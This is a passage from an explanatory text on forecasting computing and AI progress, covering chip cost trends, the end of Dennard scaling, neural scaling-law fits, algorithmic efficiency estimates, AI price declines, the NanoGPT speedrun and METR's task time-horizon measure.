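Moore's original forecast concerned only the number of components on a chip, which has grown at a steady pace. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000, a doubling every two years. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, which continues the same rate, although the chip is also much larger.

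The cost per transistor can stop falling even while the number of transistors keeps rising. If a new process fits twice as many transistors on a silicon wafer and the finished wafer costs twice as much, each transistor costs the same as before. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. Industry analysts have disagreed about whether transistors continued to get cheaper after the early 2010s.

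Clock speed is the number of cycles, or steps, a processor takes per second. The typical machine in Nordhaus's data ran at 8 million cycles a second in the 1980s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. Processors today still run at a few billion.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of computations computers could perform per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the mid-1940s. This trend became known as Koomey's law. Koomey later estimated that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000.

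Computation per dollar depends on all of these trends and on how well designers use the transistors, so it need not keep pace with any one of them. By Nordhaus's measure, computer power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 and found that processor performance had grown more slowly than Moore's law throughout the new century.

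### The end of Dennard scaling

Before the mid-2000s, a smaller transistor was also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses when switching is proportional to

*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. Shrink its length and width to 0.7 of their old size, and twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half what it was. The chip has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and uses no more power than before.

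The voltage could not keep falling, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when switched off. At a constant voltage, each smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice the heat. If the designer gives up the extra speed, power still rises by 40%. Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards.

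Designers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps with work that can be split into many parts, but not with a task whose steps must be done in order. The next table shows how the yearly fall in cost varied with the kind of work. Coyle and Hampton published their rates as base-ten logarithms, which are converted here into percentages.

| Hardware and test | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
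|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, many tasks at once (whole-number arithmetic) | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Ordinary processors, one task at a time (whole-number arithmetic) | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Ordinary processors, average of four tests | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| Graphics processors (from 2006) | – | 28% | 17% |

Graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple calculations in parallel, kept improving quickly because graphics and machine learning divide easily into such calculations. An index for computing as a whole therefore depends on how much of the work GPUs do. Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions about this share and found that the combined cost fell by between 4% and 17% a year over 2015–22, depending on the assumption.

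Extending the average rate for 2000–05 would have predicted that the cost of computation on ordinary processors would fall by a factor of 89 by 2015. It actually fell by a factor of about 8, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 11. This error was within the ten-year forecast range for transistors, which, when estimated from only five past changes, allowed for a factor of about 38 in either direction. The end of Dennard scaling was obvious to chip designers, but its effect on the cost data was within the range of normal variation.

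### AI chips since 2012

Recent records mostly concern AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI has collected data on more than 180 of them. Its *Machine learning hardware* explains that performance figures come from manufacturers' data sheets, while release prices often have to come from news coverage and price archives. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per dollar has grown 32% a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years.

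The November 2026 dashboard *Trends in AI* gives a higher figure, 49% a year. To calculate it, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The doubling time is 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

This is weak evidence of an acceleration, because the series has only 12 quarters and covers one big change of product. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecast made in mid-2024 would have suggested very little growth. The 49% figure also comes from a regression line. The random-walk method, which uses only the first and last quarters, gives about 40% a year.

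Prices are uncertain too. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses the prices they pay manufacturers. These exclude the margin an outside buyer would pay, which makes their chips look cheaper than Nvidia's.

Number formats can distort a trend even more. AI developers have found that their models work well with less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Special circuits for AI arithmetic increase speed further. In Epoch AI's data, one version of the H100 performs 67 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers on those circuits. If formats shrank from 32 bits to 4 over ten years, that change alone would add about 23% a year to chip speed. Growth from smaller formats cannot continue, since 4-bit numbers leave little or no room to shrink further. Within the 16-bit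 format, chip speed has grown by 36% a year.

Epoch AI's 49% figure largely avoids this problem because it multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits. If a chip doubles its speed by halving its precision, its score stays the same. But the score still assumes that chips reach their advertised peak speed, which they often cannot do because they have to wait for data from memory or other chips. A newer index accounts for these delays. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

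Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace to cost. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. The 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. The slower rate is closer to the overview's example, in which Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, or 32% more a year. At any of these rates, AI chips have improved more slowly than the original Koomey's law would predict.

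### Rental prices and the memory shortage

Most users rent AI chips by the hour instead of buying them, and in 2026 rental prices rose. Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Each dollar of rent therefore bought 28% less computation on the same chip.

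Prices continued to rise. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its short-term H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The same outlet's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the rise since January at 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. The figures are rough and the firm invests in AI companies, but prices clearly rose.

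Old chips perform the same when their rent rises. The increase shows that demand grew faster than supply, and it went to the chips' owners as profit. Rental prices are therefore the right data for forecasting what an AI company will pay next year, but they are a poor measure of technical progress.

Memory was one of the bottlenecks. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and the companies that make it also make DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Epoch AI describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, and says AI demand also raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles. In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius raised its charge for server memory by 41%, which gives a sense of scale, although this charge is not the same as the price of a memory chip.

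From the late 1950s to 2020, the price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell by roughly a factor of ten every five years, or 37% a year. After about 2010, the decline slowed to around 15% a year. A 41% price increase cancels nine months of decline at the long-run rate, or two years at the slower one.

The slowdown after 2010, long before the shortage, looks like a structural break. The shortage looks more like a shock, since its main cause was a surge in demand rather than a loss of ability to make memory cheaply. Memory prices also rose steeply in 2017, then collapsed in 2019 once supply caught up. A forecaster should therefore raise the price forecast for the next year or two, but has little reason yet to change the long-run slope. If prices stay high after new factories open, the case for a second break will be much stronger.

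### Forecasts that helped to fulfil themselves

Chipmakers also published forecasts. From the early 1990s, the American industry association and later an international group issued roadmaps that listed what each new generation of chips would require, and by what year. Suppliers of equipment and materials planned for the same dates, because a machine that was ready two years early or two years late would not sell. By coordinating these companies, the roadmaps helped bring about the progress they predicted. This could be one reason transistor costs fell so steadily for a technology that improved so fast.

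Coordination cannot explain the whole record, though. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computation fell by 31% a year between 1945 and 1980, before the industry had a roadmap. A roadmap also could not overcome a physical limit. The 2001 international edition of the roadmap projected clock speeds above 10 billion cycles a second by 2010, but ordinary processors that year ran at 3 or 4 billion. Companies had met the targets for transistor counts for years, but this did not show that they could meet the one for clock speed.

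The international roadmap ended in 2016, and the pace now depends on far fewer companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. A delay at either company would affect every chip designer at once, so future progress may be less steady than the past record suggests.

### The next ten years

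If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, AI computation will be 16 times cheaper in 2036 than in 2026. Farmer and Lafond's line relating volatility to speed of improvement gives a volatility of 0.23 for this rate. With 14 past yearly changes and Farmer and Lafond's correction for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the improvement has a 50% chance of being between about 6-fold and 40-fold. The 95% range runs from no improvement to about 280-fold. These figures cover hardware only, and better algorithms could lower the cost of a given AI result further.

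There are engineering reasons to adjust the central forecast both up and down. Gains from lower precision contributed to the past trend in studies that counted raw operations, but those gains are nearly used up. Progress can also slow sharply, as it did for ordinary processors, where it fell from 36% a year to 3% within two decades.

Chip prices could fall without any technical progress. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google pays close to manufacturing cost while Nvidia's customers pay a high margin. Google and its manufacturing partner Broadcom have begun selling these chips to outside customers. If that competition forced Nvidia to cut its margin, computation per dollar would jump once and then resume growing at the rate the technology allows. A forecaster who fitted a line through the jump would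 mistake it for faster technical progress.

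## Training curves, algorithmic progress and the price of AI

AI gets cheaper partly because chips improve. Developers also find ways to get the same result from less computation, and much of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which they train similar models with different amounts of data or computation. The resulting curves look much like those of Wright's law, with data or computation in place of cumulative production.

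### Neural scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the tokens in a test text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and at 20% the loss would be 1.6.

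The most widely used scaling law splits the loss into three parts:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because no one can always predict a writer's next word. The other two terms are power laws, like Wright's law. One shrinks as the model grows and the other as it trains on more text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a developer can use the formula to decide how to split a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text.

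According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Cortes and colleagues in 1993 and Hestness and colleagues in 2017 reported power laws in the amount of training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, named the pattern "scaling laws" and worked out what it implied for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, proposed the formula above in 2022.

Kaplan's team recommended spending most of any extra computation on larger models, while Hoffmann's team found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews attempts to explain the disagreement. One difference is that Kaplan's team did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share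 of a small model.

### Two fits to the same experiments

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models but published their losses only as coloured points on a chart. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the losses of 245 models from the positions and colours of the points, dropped five outliers and refitted the formula.

| Fit | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
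| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the second set of coefficients gives

*L* = 1.817 + 482.0/(10⁹)^0.3478 + 2,085.4/(2 × 10¹⁰)^0.3658 = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53

Hoffmann's coefficients also give 2.53. A model of this size is well within the range of the experiments, so both fits describe it well. Chinchilla has 70 times as many parameters and was trained on 70 times as many tokens, so training it took 4,900 times as much computation.

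| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from Hoffmann's fit | Loss from Besiroglu's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The fits diverge as soon as they are extrapolated beyond the data. For the 700-billion-parameter model, their predicted losses differ by 0.08, more than the 0.07 that Besiroglu's formula leaves for further improvement. Subtracting *E* from the loss makes the curve comparable to an experience curve. Each doubling of computation removes nearly 12% of the reducible loss, according to Besiroglu's coefficients. But *E* has a standard error of 0.03, so nobody can say precisely how much reducible loss a very large model has left.

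The two fits differ mainly because of a software setting. One of Hoffmann's co-authors later explained that their program had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which caused it to stop before it reached the best coefficients. Rounding *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper introduced a further error, adding about 13% to the data term for a typical training text. The unrounded coefficients imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas two other methods in the same paper, Chinchilla itself and Besiroglu's fit all point to about 20.

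The same fault made the error bars far too narrow. Hoffmann's team reported that the best model size grows as computation to the power *a*, with *a* between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate 0.513, with an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. An interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used a different method to read 115 points from the chart, repeated the fit, and found an interval more than 40 times as wide as the original. Even the wider intervals assume that the formula has the correct form.

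### Whether the fits extrapolate

Researchers can test a scaling law by fitting it to models trained with little computation and predicting the loss of models trained with much more. This is hindcasting with computation in place of time. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied this test to models trained on particle-physics data. The largest model used in the fit took 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. The fit predicted to within 0.66% the losses of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times as much computation.

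The choice of formula also affects accuracy. *Skaling* (2026) held back 112 expensive training runs and fitted several formulas to the rest. Hoffmann's formula missed by 3.5% on runs with a near-optimal balance of parameters and data, the runs developers care about most. A formula in which the two terms interact missed by about 0.6% overall.

These percentages understate the errors, because most of the loss is irreducible. According to Besiroglu's coefficients, more computation could reduce Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 by only 0.16. An error of 1% in the total loss is therefore 13% of the reducible part, about the same as the change in loss from doubling or halving the computation. An error of 3.5% is nearly half of the reducible part.

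Researchers disagree about how small the models used to fit scaling laws can be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when fitted to small models. But in the paper's own experiments, power laws appeared with careful tuning even in models with a few million parameters. The paper still advises care in extrapolating these laws.

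A good fit is also weak evidence for any particular theory of why scaling laws exist. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), power laws usually fitted the losses far better than exponential curves did, often with 50 to 100 times less squared error. Power laws fitted nearly as well when the models were learning to predict random walks instead of language. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents may not be universal and that the shape of the formula could result from fits that were not flexible enough. This matters less for a developer planning a model ten times larger than the last one than for someone extending the curve a millionfold, who relies much more on the formula than on the data.

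### A database of learning curves

Most scaling-law studies cover one family of models, but the Learning Curve Database (LCDB) covers many algorithms and datasets, much as the Performance Curve Database covers many technologies. For *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) trained 20 standard classification algorithms, such as decision trees and small neural networks. They listed 246 datasets, although the later version of the database counts only 196. They started with training sets of 16 examples, multiplied the size by about 1.4 at each step, and repeated each measurement on 25 random splits of the data.

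They then compared 15 formulas with the simplest forecast, that the error rate will stay at its last observed value. The table gives the average rank of five of these 16 methods, where 1 is best. The last two columns cover forecasts of the error rate at the largest training size, made from curves that stopped at 20% or 80% of that size.

| Predicted error rate with *x* training examples | Rank on the data used for fitting | Forecast rank from 20% | Forecast rank from 80% |
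|---|---|---|---|
| Last observed value | 15.6 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| *a x*^(−*b*) | 11.9 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| *a* + *b x*^(−*c*) | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| *a* + *b*(*x* + *d*)^(−*c*) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| (*ab* + *c x*^*d*)/(*b* + *x*^*d*) | 2.6 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

The plain power law forecasts badly because it has no term for irreducible error, so its predicted error always falls towards zero. Formulas with four constants did best overall. Mohr and colleagues name MMF, in the last row, as the winner, though its average rank is almost the same as that of the four-constant power law. They also warn that the fitting software often failed, which could have affected the ranking. In forecasts made from 80% of the data, repeating the last value beat every formula, because most curves had flattened by then. It came almost last at describing the data used for fitting, so fit was again a poor guide to forecast accuracy.

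Every formula in the table except the MMF curve can bend in only one direction, but some real curves bend in both. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering expanded the database to 32 algorithms and 265 datasets and measured four times as many training sizes. They call a curve ill-behaved if more data significantly raises the error rate at some point, or if the gains from extra data grow instead of shrinking. About 15% of the curves were ill-behaved, almost twice the share they found in the older version. Fitting errors were more than ten times as large for curves that got worse at some point as for those that never did.

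A few algorithms produced most of the ill-behaved curves. The share was 1.5% for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 74% for a neural network called TabNet. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, and suspect that TabNet's defaults suit larger datasets than most of theirs. For an ordinary small neural network, putting all the inputs on a common scale removed most of the problem. The results therefore apply to untuned algorithms on modest tables of data, and do not give the failure rate for large language models. Still, forecasters have reason to check how often a type of curve is ill-behaved before extrapolating from one example.

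### From loss to skill

Most people want a language model to write working code or answer questions correctly, but loss is an average over all the words in a text, most of which have little to do with either task. Two models with the same loss can differ in skill if one predicts common phrases better and the other predicts arithmetic better.

Skill can also change abruptly while loss changes smoothly. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. Its success rate rises to 36% if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and to 82% at 99%. After a model has learned to predict text, developers also train it further, which can greatly improve its skills without changing the original loss curve.

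One solution is to leave out the loss and fit task results directly to computation. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) did this for models that used up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and predicted the accuracy of models that used up to 6.7 times as many with an average error below three percentage points. But the fit excluded results less than five points above random guessing because they were too noisy, which limits its use for predicting when models will first be able to do a task.

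*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested longer extrapolations. On the benchmark it studied, forecasts of the share of problems solved were useful only if the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth as much computation as the target model. Above that threshold, the errors levelled off at about 10% of the logarithm of the share solved. An error of that size would give a forecast of 47% or 54% for a true success rate of 50%, and 0.6% or 1.6% for a true rate of 1%.

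### Measuring algorithmic progress

A scaling law describes one method at one time. As methods improve, models reach the same loss with less computation, and researchers call this algorithmic progress. To estimate it, they collect results from models of different dates and sizes and add time to the scaling law. A simplified version is

*L* = *E* + *k* (*C* e^(*gt*))^(−*γ*)

where *C* is training computation, *t* is the year and *C* e^(*gt*) is called effective computation. Two models have the same loss if their effective computation is the same. The computation needed for a given loss therefore falls by a factor of e^*g* each year.

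Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted models of this kind to hundreds of published results. They estimated that better algorithms double effective computation every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central rate, a language model in 2023 needed about a twentieth of the computation needed in 2020 to reach the same loss. Compounded over ten years, the central estimate gives a 20,000-fold gain, but the interval runs from about 340-fold to 100 million-fold.

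Date and computation are hard to separate in such data because developers used more computation almost every year, with the amount used to train notable models growing about fourfold annually. The same problem undermined the Nordhaus formula, in which time and cumulative production rose together. If a method works better at larger scale, a regression can attribute the improvement to the date. Ho and colleagues checked for one version of this problem by letting the scaling exponents change over time. The estimated changes were tiny and did not improve predictions, so they left these changes out of their model.

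### Progress that depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments instead of historical results. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for better data and other techniques they had not tested brought the total to about 76, compared with 22,000 from a regression on historical models.

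They traced most of the missing progress to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The other was the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's.

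Extrapolating to the 2023 computing budget on the trend for notable models, which is well below that of the largest models, gives a factor of 352 for the Transformer and 3.7 for the new advice. The other changes counted contribute a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho's estimate is 6.5 times higher, a gap that better data or many small innovations could explain.

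This is convincing evidence that some gains grow with scale, but the figure of 352 is much less certain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² operations. That is an extrapolation of about 100,000-fold, compared with 113-fold in the particle physics test. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the progress. They also acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTM.

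The measured rate of progress depends on what the newest model is compared with. Suppose developers add mixture of experts, a technique that uses only part of a model for each token, to Transformers that grow every year. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM of equal computation, because the models keep growing, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Both figures are correct, but a developer who already uses Transformers needs the second to estimate how much computation the new technique will save.

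Small developers also gain less from algorithmic progress than the headline rate suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient in a decade. Moore's law, doubling every two years, would give a 32-fold improvement over the same period. Their results also imply that algorithmic progress could slow if computing budgets stop growing, so forecasters should not extrapolate algorithmic efficiency and computing budgets independently.

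*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales but offers another explanation. Developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computation each year. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them. The historical record cannot settle this because it contains no long period of flat computing budgets.

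All these estimates concern the computation needed to learn from text, so they leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in training computation, though it requires much more computation for each answer.

### The price of a fixed score

Customers usually pay for AI models by the token, and Epoch AI has measured how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. Using leading models' results on six benchmarks, it chose a score on each, such as GPT-4's, and recorded the cheapest model that reached that score at each date. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The data ran from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest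 declines came in the last year, so Epoch AI is unsure whether they will persist.

A price that falls 9-fold a year is 81 times lower after two years, and one that falls 900-fold a year is 810,000 times lower. A range this wide is evidence that "a fixed level of AI performance" covers several products with different prices. The declines may also be fast partly because each record starts with the first model to reach a score, which is often a new and expensive flagship. The price then drops when a smaller model reaches the same score a few months later.

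Other measures give slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, or nearly threefold a year. It also reports that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These halving times are for market tiers rather than fixed scores, so they leave out any improvement in the models within a tier.

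The price per token can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. In an Epoch AI comparison summarised in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a model from April 2025 used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. A model from December 2025 reached the same score with 5 million. Even if each token had cost twice as much, the total cost would have fallen by 77%. Conversely, a model with a low price per token can be expensive to use if it reasons at great length. The total cost of completing a test is therefore a better measure than the price per token.

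A fixed benchmark score is only an approximate unit of quality. Developers may train new models on questions similar to those in a well-known benchmark, and a model trained this way can match an older one's score without being as useful on other tasks. The fall in price then overstates progress. It can also understate progress if the newer model is faster or better at tasks the benchmark leaves out. The same constant-unit problem affected televisions and transistors.

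Competition also affects prices. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* looked separately at models with open licences, which any company can run and sell. Their prices fell more slowly and at more similar rates across levels of quality. If competition keeps margins on these models thin, their prices are better evidence of technical progress than those of proprietary models. Prices for the best models have not followed the same trend. *The Price of Progress* points out that much of the recent improvement on benchmarks required more expensive models, so a company that always buys the newest model may pay more over time.

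### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with a much cleaner unit, the time it takes to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text is 3.28 or lower. According to ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's documentation from February 2025, contestants may change almost anything about the model and the training method, but they must use the same text, divided into the same tokens. They must also run their program enough times to show that it reaches the target on average.

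The hardware, data and required loss therefore stay constant, and any fall in training time comes from better methods or software. After the 21st record, the organisers changed the timing rules, which added about four seconds. They timed the same program again under the new rules, so anyone can join the two parts of the series. The rules also exclude some real progress, such as a contestant's run in January 2025 that reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a better way of dividing text into tokens.

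The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026 contestants had brought the time down to 1.43 minutes over 77 entries.

| Entry | Date | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 minutes |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 minutes |
| 21 | January 2025 | 2.93 minutes (3.00 under the new rules) |
| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 minutes |

Early progress was fast partly because many entries added techniques that researchers already used elsewhere. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025 before falling to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and many of the later improvements had not appeared anywhere else.

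A forecaster who extended the exponential trend from the first eight months would have predicted a training time of one or two seconds by March 2026. The actual time was 86 seconds. A power law in the number of entries, drawn through the first and 21st, predicts 56 seconds for the 77th, which is much closer. But this forecast uses the number of later entries, which nobody knew in January 2025. Tests of Wright's law use later production in the same way. The number of entries is also a poor measure of effort because the list leaves out failed attempts.

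Most of the improvement came from needing less computation. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimated how many operations each entry used and found that they fell about as fast as the training time. By early 2025, the program needed 0.73 billion tokens, down from 10 billion. Software changes also helped. A new way of computing one part of the model cut the time by 30% in a single entry, and upgrading a software library saved 8%.

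It is harder to tell how much of this would carry over to large models. The contest's model has only 124 million parameters, and the organisers expect some of the tricks not to scale. In October 2024, when the record was 12 to 13 minutes, they applied the same methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576. The saving was 2.5-fold, compared with about 3.5-fold in the contest at that time.

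The longer record for GPT-2 shows slower progress. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), says the model originally cost about $43,000 to train, and that doing slightly better cost $73 in January 2026. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year over seven years. The hourly price of a chip fell from $8 to about $3, and the number of chip-hours fell 220-fold. The fall in chip-hours reflects both faster chips and better algorithms, some of which came from the speedrun.

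## How AI capability is turned into a curve

AI capability has no unit like the dollars per watt used to price solar modules, so researchers have to construct a measure before they can fit a trend to it. How they construct it affects the shape of the curve. Benchmark scores are the obvious data to use, but a single benchmark rarely covers more than a few years of progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32% and GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Since 2024 all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't score much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

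Two measures cover a longer period. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tests models on tasks that take people anything from a second to more than a day. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, that let it work through a task in steps. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

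Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has four steps:

1. Time human experts on each task.
2. Run the agent on the same tasks several times and record each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

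The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 were single steps that take 30 seconds or less, which METR wrote to measure early models such as GPT-2. People needed three seconds to pick out a particular type of file from a list of four, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and eight hours to rewrite a financial program to run much faster on graphics chips.

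The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. The geometric mean suits human times because they tend to differ by ratios rather than by fixed amounts.

The logistic curve is

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the predicted success rate on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%.

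Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of each of five lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of ten | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 79% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 53% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 26% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

The best fit has *h* at about 70 minutes and *β* at 0.87. Since σ(*x*) is 0.8 when *x* is log 4, the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), or about 14 minutes. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested likewise had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

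An agent can have a 50% success rate because it always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, or because it has an even chance on each attempt. Real agents are somewhere in between. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same task therefore provides less information than adding a new one.

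### Who timed the tasks

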